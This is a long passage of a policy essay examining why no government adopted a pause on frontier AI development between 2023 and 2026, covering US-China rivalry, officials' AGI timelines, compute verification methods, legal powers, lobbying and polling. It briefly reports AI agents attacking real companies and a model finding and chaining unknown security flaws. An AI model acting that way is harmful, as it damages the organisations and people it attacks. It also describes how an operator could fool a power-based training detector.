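This point deserves limited weight for two reasons. In the spring of 2023 the controls were only months old and Chinese companies could still use the chips they already had, so a shortage would probably have slowed them less over six months than over several years. The effect could also be counted twice. If *L* measures how long China needs at its speed under the controls, it already includes their effect, and only a further tightening would lower *s*.

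The controls also had gaps. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Such a rule still seemed necessary four years after the first controls, which suggests that officials in 2023 could not safely have assumed a low value of *s*. Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This would keep a lead in chips, which is easier for a government to manage than a lead in models.

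American models may have been speeding up China's progress. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of another. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies were right, Chinese laboratories could have kept learning from GPT-4 during a pause, but the lack of newer American models would have lowered *s* as they approached the frontier.

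However, the controls made a joint pause harder to negotiate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the obvious question for Beijing in the Los Angeles Times: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She said both countries want to prevent the other from gaining a chokepoint over them. The controls made it less risky for the United States to pause alone, but they therefore also gave China a reason to distrust any invitation to a joint pause. American officials could have offered to relax the controls in return for a halt, but they would have had to give up an existing protection for a promise they might not trust.

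### Whether talk of a race makes the race worse

Some scholars think the language of competition is itself harmful. In *China, US launch AI dialogue*, a Chinese expert warned that rivalry puts incentives at odds with safety and amplifies mistrust. She added that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. The Center for American Progress, which reported Bessent's remark about pausing, thought the administration nevertheless had an obligation to explore pacing with China.

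The disagreement depends on what each government would want if it could trust the other. Both may prefer stopping together to racing, and each may continue only because it expects the other to. In that case, an American official who says China will not pause makes a race more likely, because Beijing will infer that Washington does not intend to stop. But if either government would rather keep developing AI even after the other has stopped, friendlier language will not produce a pause.

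Rounds spoke as though the first description were true, since he wanted to know whether China would do the same. Vance's Paris speech fits the second much better, because he valued AI's benefits and American leadership regardless of what other countries did. Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" also fits the second.

The rivalry was real. China's government wanted its companies to catch up, the United States wanted to stop them, and both acted on those aims. The Chinese expert called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects such as testing methods and joint exercises. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, likewise thought a broad agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening on the most dangerous risks. The critics have a stronger case that the rhetoric discouraged inquiry, because officials who were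 sure a pause would hand China the lead had no reason to ask whether it would. Asking in 2023 would have had little downside.

### The dialogue of September 2026

The two governments finally agreed to regular talks when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and scheduled the next exchange for November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both but was less enthusiastic about the name, saying only that it respected "the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. On 28 September Guo, who had complained of fearmongering two weeks earlier, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

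An incident channel would let one government quickly tell the other that, for example, an AI agent had broken into its computers by accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would be used only after something had gone wrong, and it would not require either side to stop training.

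Supporters of the talks mostly wanted them to stay modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended exchanging technical practices and excluding export controls from the discussions. Because the 2024 talks had stalled, they also wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. Their advice might well produce better conversations, but a joint pause would be almost impossible to negotiate if neither side could discuss chips. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

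The two governments made some further progress in November. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had ruled out a pause in September, said in a speech that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). If both governments keep to it, this would extend the 2024 agreement well beyond nuclear weapons. But the account is Bessent's. Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks, which Rediff also quotes, is more general and refers to preventing security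 risks and keeping AI under human control.

The chip dispute continued throughout, and in the week of the meeting Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new American rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

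At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also said that the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain superintelligence, though he admitted that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. As of November 2026, this was the plainest public refusal of any joint restraint on AI development, although American officials had argued since 2023 that a joint pause was hopeless because China would refuse.

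## How near officials thought AGI was, and what that did to their answers

How much a country loses by falling behind depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. A country that loses six months to China has decades to catch up if AGI is fifty years away, but may not have time if it is two years away. One would therefore expect officials who disagreed about when AGI would arrive to disagree about a pause.

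Officials' views on how near AGI was mostly did not change their answers to calls for a pause. Someone who thinks AGI is distant can say that no pause is needed yet, and someone who thinks it is near can say that a pause would be too risky for any country. Both arguments are reasonable. But if officials who expect AGI at very different times all refuse a pause, those expectations probably did not decide their answer.

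### Dates on the record

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus said that AGI would eventually replace a large share of human jobs, but that "we're not that close" to it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, his figure was "maybe let's say it's 50 years". This was a rough guess. Moments earlier he had said that nobody knew whether the change in jobs would take 10 years or 100, and he later said that much greater self-improvement by AI systems could come in two years or in twenty.

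Sam Altman was vaguer about timing. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that reaching AGI "may take a long time", and that he wanted licensing because of what AI would become on the way there. Near the end of the hearing he said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Senator Blumenthal, who had talked to him privately, replied that the increased danger "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate".

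Blumenthal may not have had extinction in mind when he made this remark. He had called the loss of jobs his "biggest nightmare". He also quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of employment. A senator can believe that powerful AI is close and still see the danger as unemployment, which stopping a training run would not obviously remedy.

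Matt Clifford, who was advising Rishi Sunak on the Foundation Model Taskforce, made headlines three weeks later with a much shorter timeline. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) put the danger within two years and quoted him as saying that people did not yet know how to control the models. But in the original television interview, he had placed AI overtaking human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum", according to the business site Verdict. He then said that headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

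His case for control did not depend on the two-year date, because he said people could already use AI to devise bioweapons or launch large cyber attacks. The IET also reported that he wanted regulation to stop AI tools becoming "very powerful" systems that people would struggle to control. Taken literally, that is closer to a limit on development than anything Sunak proposed. In October, Sunak said he would not rush to regulate.

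Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, discussed when AGI might arrive in March 2025, after leaving office. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he believed transformative AI, which would profoundly change society, would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* gives his estimate as a few years, likely within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Buchanan wanted policymakers to take this prospect more seriously, but Understanding AI noted that it was far from clear what that would involve.

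At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that "some expect" models approaching human reasoning within a year. By 20 May she had adopted the forecast as the Commission's own. Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", according to the text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business association. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU had committed 90 per cent of the existing one from the start and she thought nobody could plan that far ahead when technology moved so quickly.

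David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on 9 August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his evidence: the leading models were clustering around similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different skills. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) adds that he counted five major American companies competing vigorously and admitted that the situation "could change".

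| Date | Who | Stated belief | Answer on a pause, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Gary Marcus, witness | AGI in "maybe" 50 years | A pause is unrealistic; hold back mass deployment until there is a safety case |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, witness | More capable systems "maybe not super far" away | No pause by the calendar; stop if a model proves dangerous |
| 16 May 2023 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Greater danger may be closer than many appreciate | No; "the world won't wait" |
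| June 2023 | Matt Clifford, adviser to Sunak | Two years is at the fast end of forecasts | Regulate so that people keep control |
| March 2025 | Ben Buchanan, former Biden adviser | Probably before the end of the decade | Take AGI more seriously; his administration had regulated without a pause |
| 20 May 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen | Near-human reasoning in 2026 | None given; make the budget more flexible |
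| 9 August 2025 | David Sacks, adviser to Trump | Predictions of rapid take-off have failed | None given; competition is working well |

The dates in the table refer to more than one event. A model could approach human reasoning in 2026 and still be unable to do most intellectual work, so von der Leyen and Buchanan may have disagreed less than their dates suggest. Sacks gave no date. He was talking about how quickly AI would improve after it reached a certain level, so someone could share his view and still expect AGI by 2028.

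### The argument from a near date

No official set out in full the argument that AGI was too near for a pause, but it can be pieced together from what several of them said. The argument is that AGI will arrive within a few years, whoever builds it, and the first country to have it will gain an advantage that others cannot easily reverse. Trump meant roughly the latter when he said that whoever wins AI wins. On this argument, a pause now would come at the worst time, when a few months might decide who is first. It would also come too late, because governments would need years to agree on terms and learn to check compliance, and AGI would arrive first.

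Senator Cory Booker thought it was too late for a different reason. He told Marcus in May 2023 that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", because AI was already spreading around the world. His argument is persuasive for existing models, since no government can recall every copy of a model once a company has published its weights.

Marcus answered Booker that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles". He said that machines that could substantially improve themselves did not exist yet, and that there were other dangers still ahead. This was a good reply, because the pause letter's signatories had asked companies to hold off training models that nobody had built, but Marcus did not press the point.

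The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the idea that events were beyond governments' control. In its view, talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use, "as though the race to create AGI has its own momentum". Governments supply much of that momentum by investing, using executive authority and refusing to regulate. A government that is pushing companies forward cannot reasonably say that nothing will slow them down, although it can say that other governments would keep pushing theirs.

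Supporters of a pause draw the opposite conclusion from a near date. By this reasoning, a pause helps only if AGI would otherwise arrive before researchers learn how to control it. Suppose they need ten more years. If AGI is fifty years away, as Marcus suggested, they have forty years to spare and a pause adds nothing. If AGI is two years away, it will arrive eight years too early. Each month of delay shortens that gap by a month, so a six-month pause closes one-sixteenth of it.

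So if AGI is near, each month of delay is more valuable, but six months looks much too short. On these numbers, the right request would be a halt until the safety work was done. The calculation also assumes that safety research can continue at full speed while training stops. If researchers learn mainly by studying newer and more capable models, a pause would slow their work too, and the gap would close more slowly or not at all.

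The disadvantages of a pause also grow as AGI gets closer, because there is less time to make up lost ground. A near date therefore strengthens the case both for and against a pause, and does not settle the question. Whether the first country to build AGI could control it matters more. A lead of a few months might be very valuable to a country that could control AGI, but a country that could not would only be the first to have an accident.

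The claim that there is no time left for a pause also applies to regulation, because laws and inspections take years too. Anyone who thinks AGI will arrive before governments can organise a pause should doubt that they can set up a licensing agency in time. Most of the officials who rejected a pause did not want that conclusion. Booker wanted Congress to regulate AI, and Blumenthal went on to propose licences. There was also more time than the claim implied, enough for seven six-month pauses between the May 2023 hearing and November 2026, though whether anyone could have enforced even one is a separate question.

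### Whether the beliefs moved the decisions

Hardly any officials mentioned how near they thought AGI was when they answered calls for a pause, though one would expect them to if that belief had decided their answer. When Blumenthal, Booker and Altman rejected a pause at the May 2023 hearing, none of them gave a date as a reason, although Blumenthal thought the danger might be close and Altman had cited AGI in arguing for licences.

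Von der Leyen did cite a date as a reason for a decision, but only about how the EU should plan its spending. Someone who really expected machines to reason almost like people within a year might also have mentioned safety, though a budget conference is perhaps not the place for it. But in Paris she had followed the forecast by saying that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and this one was "focused on action".

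According to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission moved its expected date for AGI from about 2050 to 2026 between one budget and the next. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the Commission's AI Continent plan as expecting the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The EU also wanted to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. The paper objects that this kind of speculation was shaping policy. If that is right, the belief that AGI was near had a considerable effect on the Commission, but it pushed the Commission to build faster.

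Sacks, too, kept opposing restraint when his argument changed. In August 2025 he gave four reasons for thinking that AI's effect on the economy was fine, beginning with competition among the companies, Fortune (2025) reported. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

The two positions are hard to reconcile. If companies keep overtaking one another and no model pulls far ahead, a developer that falls a few months behind can recover, and a short pause should do less harm than officials feared. The race argument is much stronger if there is a rapid take-off. Sacks could reply, as JD Vance had argued in Paris, that a rival can use a delay to win customers who are hard to win back. That commercial worry is reasonable, but it has little to do with when AGI arrives.

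Governments seem to have responded more to what models could already do than to forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in June 2026 the US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. According to Anthropic and its partners, its Mythos model could search large amounts of code on its own and combine previously unknown security flaws. The block restricted use of the models, not training, so it was far from a pause. Still, a specific, demonstrated danger led an administration that had opposed limits on AI for a year and a half to impose one, which years of predictions had not done.

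A third way to check whether timelines affected officials' answers is to compare people who disagreed about the date. Marcus and Altman gave the senators opposite impressions of how near AGI was, and neither supported the six-month pause. The Biden administration, which Buchanan advised, took a near date seriously, and Trump, whom Sacks advised, cancelled its main AI order, but neither government asked a laboratory to stop training. Biden's order did require companies to report large training runs, so the AI Now Institute understates the difference between the two presidents when it calls the US government the "chief enabler" of American AI companies under both. Timelines may have influenced milder measures such as this one, but Trump revoked the order more than six months before Sacks announced that the doomers had been wrong, which weakens the case.

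Expecting AGI soon was neither necessary nor sufficient for supporting a pause. The Future of Life Institute's staff expected AGI sooner than most people did and asked for a pause. Blumenthal also thought the danger was closer than most people did, but he opposed a pause. Marcus thought AGI was decades away but had signed the pause letter because he was worried about the unreliable systems that companies were already releasing.

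These comparisons are limited because every government refused to pause, so there is none that agreed to compare with the rest. Timelines might still matter in combination with another belief, such as a conviction that AGI would be uncontrollable, which few of these officials expressed. The comparisons suggest only that a change in when officials expected AGI was not enough on its own to change their answer on a pause.

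There is little evidence about legislators as a group. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, which asked what risks and benefits they expected from AI and which policies they favoured. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two surveys, with Republicans consistently less supportive. The second survey came after the release of ChatGPT, which many analysts credit for the wider surge in AI regulation, but the researchers could not rule out other causes for the rise in support. The officials also felt uncertain about AI's effects and unprepared to make decisions about it.

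This fits what happened in Washington and London, where visible progress in AI led to more support among politicians for rules but not for a halt. The evidence is only indirect, though, because local officials could not have ordered a national pause, and their views may differ from those of senators who had received classified briefings.

### Where the dates came from

The Commission's forecast has the best-documented origin, because the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked to see the evidence behind it. According to the Italian newspaper L'Indipendente (2025), the Commission answered about three months later that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named as experts Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Sam Altman.

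In November 2025 more than 70 AI scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The number of signatories later passed 200. They objected that she was repeating technology companies' marketing claims. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports their complaint that remarks by Altman, Huang and Amodei reflected commercial incentives rather than peer-reviewed evidence.

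The scientists had a good point about those three. A chief executive who says that AI will soon reason like a person is also telling investors that his company is about to become more valuable. The three forecasts are not independent either, since the executives share that incentive and read much of the same research. But they also see unreleased models before anyone else, so their forecasts deserve some weight.

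Bengio is harder to dismiss in this way because he is an academic and had signed the pause letter. If the Commission took its date partly from him, it accepted his sense of urgency but not his call for a pause.

A company may also have influenced Blumenthal's belief, since he mentioned his private conversations with Altman just before saying that the danger might be close. Buchanan's sources are less clear. Ezra Klein, who interviewed him for the New York Times, had been hearing the same message from people in AI laboratories and in government, and these groups talk to each other. Marcus objected in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein was too certain that AGI was imminent, though Marcus agreed that it would matter a great deal when it came.

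Surveys of researchers offered officials a less commercial source of forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews two that asked when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, a demanding standard close to AGI. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. The later survey's median is still 21 years after von der Leyen's date, although she was describing an easier milestone.

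Relying on these surveys would not have been much safer. The median moved by 13 years between one survey and the next, and researchers gave substantially different answers when the question was worded differently. An official in 2023 could have found a respectable source for almost any date. Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at predicting when it will advance, and nobody has a record of correct AGI predictions.

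A near date helped von der Leyen argue for a flexible budget and more computing power, and Sacks, a technology investor in an administration that disliked regulation, had reasons to welcome evidence that the pessimists were wrong. But people can sincerely believe things that are convenient for them, and the record of what these officials said and did does not show whether they would have said something else if another date had suited them better.

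### How the dates have fared

By late 2026, two of the dates had passed or nearly passed. The two years that newspapers attributed to Clifford ended in June 2025 without AI killing large numbers of people, but he had already rejected that reading, so it is unfair to count it against him. His worry about cyber attacks has held up fairly well, since OpenAI's agents attacked real companies the following summer.

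Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 looks better than many of her critics probably expected. A model that can find and combine unknown security flaws on its own is doing work that requires a lot of reasoning from skilled people. But "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score, and a forecast made on poor evidence can still turn out roughly right. Speaking to G7 leaders in June 2026, she asked for European citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely.

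Neither Buchanan's date for AGI nor Marcus's has passed, but fifty years looked much less likely in November 2026, when the British prime minister was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

That warning also bears on Sacks's argument. He was right that several companies were still competing at the frontier, and the leapfrogging he described showed that none had yet pulled far ahead. But it was much weaker evidence of what would happen once a model could do most of the work of improving itself, which is when the take-off he dismissed was supposed to begin. He did not claim in August 2025 that any model had reached that point.

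## Why no government adopted a pause: the explanations compared

Every national government declined to pause AI development, so it is hard to tell why. If some had paused, one could ask what they had in common. Fear of China, the difficulty of checking compliance, weak legal powers, company influence, public opinion and disagreement among experts all fit the outcome, and several may have mattered at once. But these explanations predict different things in particular cases.

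| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Countries with no frontier developer should have been readier to support a pause |
| Feasibility | Governments should have accepted stops they could check, and paid for research on the rest |
| Legal power | Officials who wanted a pause should have asked for the power to order one |
| Industry influence | Governments should have become more willing when companies asked for restraint |
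| Public opinion | Worried voters should have changed the answer |
| Divided experts and no accident | Agreement among developers, or a serious incident, should have changed the answer |

### Countries with little to protect

India had no company competing with OpenAI in the spring of 2023. On 5 April Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, told parliament that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". He was answering an MP's question about regulation in general, not about the pause letter. Deccan Herald reported that his written answer acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, which he thought standards and good practice could address. According to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*, he expected AI to have a "kinetic effect" on the growth of business. Days before Vaishnaw's answer, the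 head of Zoho, an Indian software company, had asked the government to act at once.

India's answer counts against the simplest version of the rivalry explanation, that governments refused a pause because they had a lead to lose. It fits a broader version, in which countries that want to lead also have a reason to dislike a halt, as Europeans did in 2025. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the government wanted to make India a global leader in AI. Two months after refusing to regulate AI, the ministry indicated that it would do so through a planned Digital India Act, according to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023). It was still not planning a halt.

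Canada and Japan did not order a halt either. Canada is a poor test, because Cohere, which later signed the White House's voluntary commitments, is a Canadian company. Japan is a better one, but all these cases are weaker evidence than they look. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped nothing in a country where nobody was training them, so its government could ignore the letter as easily as endorse it. A fairer test would be whether such countries pressed the United States and China to stop, and none is known to have led such an effort in 2023.

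UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, had no developers or national lead to protect. On 30 March 2023 it responded to the letter by calling on countries to implement its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence immediately. Fox News reported that the agency said the Recommendation "provides all necessary safeguards", although member states had endorsed it in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

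The White House, a British minister and members of the European Parliament also answered the letter by pointing to policies they already had or were drafting. This suggests that officials, asked to respond quickly to a new demand, offered the policy they had already spent years on. That explanation, which doesn't involve China, accounts well for the first few weeks but not for refusals two or three years later.

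### What a pause would have had to define and check

A government that wanted to enforce a pause first had to define what it was forbidding. A limit on capabilities comes closer to what people fear, but a compute threshold is easier to apply before training starts. There is little agreement on where to set that threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four gave a limit above which training would be forbidden, and the highest, 10^27 FLOP, was a thousand times the lowest, 10^24 FLOP.

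Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors enforcing a pause would have to check that known data centres do nothing forbidden, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that no hidden data centres exist. They think the first two checks are technically manageable because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their essential components. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a known site.

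Finding hidden sites is harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Someone trying to conceal a site might hide 10,000 chips or more.

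Whether this matters depends on the threshold and the length of the pause. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak rate, a hidden site would need roughly the time shown in the table to complete a forbidden run.

| Chips at the site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9½ months | 8 years |
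| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |

On these assumptions, a developer violating the pause would have needed about 1,600 chips to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP within six months. A short pause at that threshold would therefore have left a fairly narrow range of sites, those with about 1,600 to 10,000 chips, that could finish such a run without being detected by satellite. A lower threshold or a longer pause makes the problem much worse, because smaller sites could then complete a prohibited run.

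Tracking chips is a more promising method, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends it over searching for rogue data centres. It would work best for chips that manufacturers have yet to sell. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have been traced to an owner. They think that many of the rest could be traced too, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

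Inspectors at a known site would still have to tell forbidden training from permitted uses, such as answering customers' questions. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let its technical body limit how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs depend on fast connections. Inspectors could also measure electricity. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to work the chip's operator had declared, so that anything else would look unusual. He then tried five ways of disguising training.

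The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator could defeat it by cheating while the inspector was making the reference recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm level stopped the detector from catching training disguised in one particular way, and the inspector had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also used a small model on a single chip, whereas a frontier training run uses many thousands of chips.

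In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND-led paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about verification than RAND's president, who told senators in 2023 that a verifiable pause was close to impossible. They think states could eventually use six largely independent kinds of check: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. States could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

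In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use and found that those a treaty would most need were the least mature. For example, a chip might regularly save a record of the model it was training, so that inspectors could later repeat part of the training and check whether the results matched. Nobody has made this secure and efficient enough for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely. A government that had started in May 2023 could have expected them to be widespread sometime between late 2028 and 2031.

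A long halt would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. The paper lists 28 ways to police research anyway, including whistleblower rewards, sting operations and lie detectors, and some of them would be hard to accept in a free country.

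Officials who said in 2023 that nobody could verify an international pause were mostly right, particularly about an open-ended one. But this difficulty does not explain why no government tried a domestic pause. A few well-known companies trained the leading models, largely in buildings they did not hide, and Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now. Governments also did not act as though verification were the main obstacle. Officials who wanted a pause but lacked the tools to verify it would have had good reason to commission them, yet Ansari found that the United States, the EU and Britain all relied on the amount of computation that companies reported, and that none had built an independent technical way to check it.

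### Who could have given the order

Senator Booker remarked that no body existed to enforce a pause. Probably no one in the United States had the legal power to order one in 2023 either, or at least not without facing a court challenge.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum, concluded that robust oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation". It identified five existing sources of authority as promising for parts of that oversight: the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's power to protect consumers. Most of these are poorly suited to regulating a training run. Export controls apply when technology goes abroad or to foreigners, funding conditions bind only recipients, and consumer protection law mainly concerns what companies offer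 to the public.

The Defense Production Act was the most likely legal basis for a pause. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explained that Biden did use the Act, but only to make companies disclose information. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that he lacked the statutory authority for specific provisions of his order. The legal website Lawfare called the Act an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards, because Congress had designed its main powers of compulsion for "steel mills and tank factories". Since even the power to require disclosure was contested, a president's power to stop a training run was much more doubtful.

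Lawyers also disagreed about the alternatives. LawAI considered emergency economic powers promising, while another article in Lawfare, on whether a president could make companies submit their models for vetting, dismissed them fairly easily. The two addressed different questions, but a White House lawyer in 2023 could not have promised that either route would work.

In Europe, the AI Act was still a draft. Italy showed that an existing law could stop an AI product quickly when it became the first Western country to ban ChatGPT, on privacy grounds. But the ban applied to the use of ChatGPT in Italy, and OpenAI could keep training models in the United States. A privacy regulator can in principle object to the personal data a company trains on, but that is an indirect way to deal with a dangerous model. In November 2026, a British parliamentary committee still listed a "power to stop" among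 the gaps in the law, so ministers probably lacked a clear one in 2023.

Weak legal powers therefore explain well why no government imposed an immediate moratorium in the spring of 2023, when a six-month pause could have ended before a legislature passed anything. They explain less with each later year, because legislatures can create new powers. Few of the officials who refused a pause said they would have ordered one if the law had allowed it. In June 2026, the American government found a way to block access to Anthropic's latest models once it was worried enough, which suggests that officials look harder for legal authority when they want to use it.

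### What the companies asked for

In 2023 the leading AI companies had ample access to the US officials and legislators who might have imposed a pause, from the White House meeting in May to the Senate's private forums in the autumn. None of these companies asked for a pause, and no government adopted one. This outcome is consistent with industry having shaped the decision, but also with officials having reached it independently.

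Altman asked for licensing in May 2023 and Congress had not granted it by late 2026, which is harder to reconcile with a powerful industry. Perhaps he expected this, since a company can safely ask in public for a law it doubts will pass. American lobbying disclosures would not settle this, because they record how much a company spent and on which subjects, but not which side it took.

Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 report that technology lobbyists appeared to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead. If so, the industry and rivalry explanations overlap, since companies used the fear of China to fight regulation. But lobbyists did not have to introduce this fear to the Senate, where Mike Rounds had expressed it on the day the pause letter made the news.

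Companies can also influence governments without lobbying them. When the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, investors worried about tighter rules for data centres and slower growth in AI. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that the Nasdaq fell by 5.5 per cent in a day and Nvidia by 9.3 per cent. A president who watches the stock market can see what a pause might do to it without hearing from an executive. This influence was probably weaker in the spring of 2023, when much less of the economy depended on AI, so it explains the later refusals better than the first ones.

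### What voters wanted

Public worry grew, but governments still did not adopt a pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported about six months after the letter that voters were repeatedly telling pollsters about their concerns, while work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". By the time of the 2026 midterms, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV found that 73 per cent of Americans thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and a majority across both parties wanted stricter regulation.

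These figures strongly suggest that people are uneasy about AI, but they are little evidence of support for a pause. People who fear for their jobs might want retraining or a tax on automation, and people who want stricter rules might be satisfied with Blumenthal's. Pollsters would have to ask about a halt directly to measure support for one, and the result would depend on whether the question described a six-month delay or a ban.

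Politicians can also ignore a view that most voters hold if hardly any of them feel strongly enough to vote on it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous but still choose a candidate because of food prices. This is a plausible reason why politicians could safely refuse a pause in 2023. The Democratic victory in the 2026 midterms does not show that this had changed, because voters may have chosen Democrats over other issues. Still, The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that the result and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

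### The test of 2026

In 2023 an official could fairly have said that experts disagreed and that nothing terrible had happened. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their own cause, while other critics accused them of exaggerating what the models could do. If expert disagreement and the absence of a disaster were the real obstacles to a pause, governments should have changed their answer in 2026.

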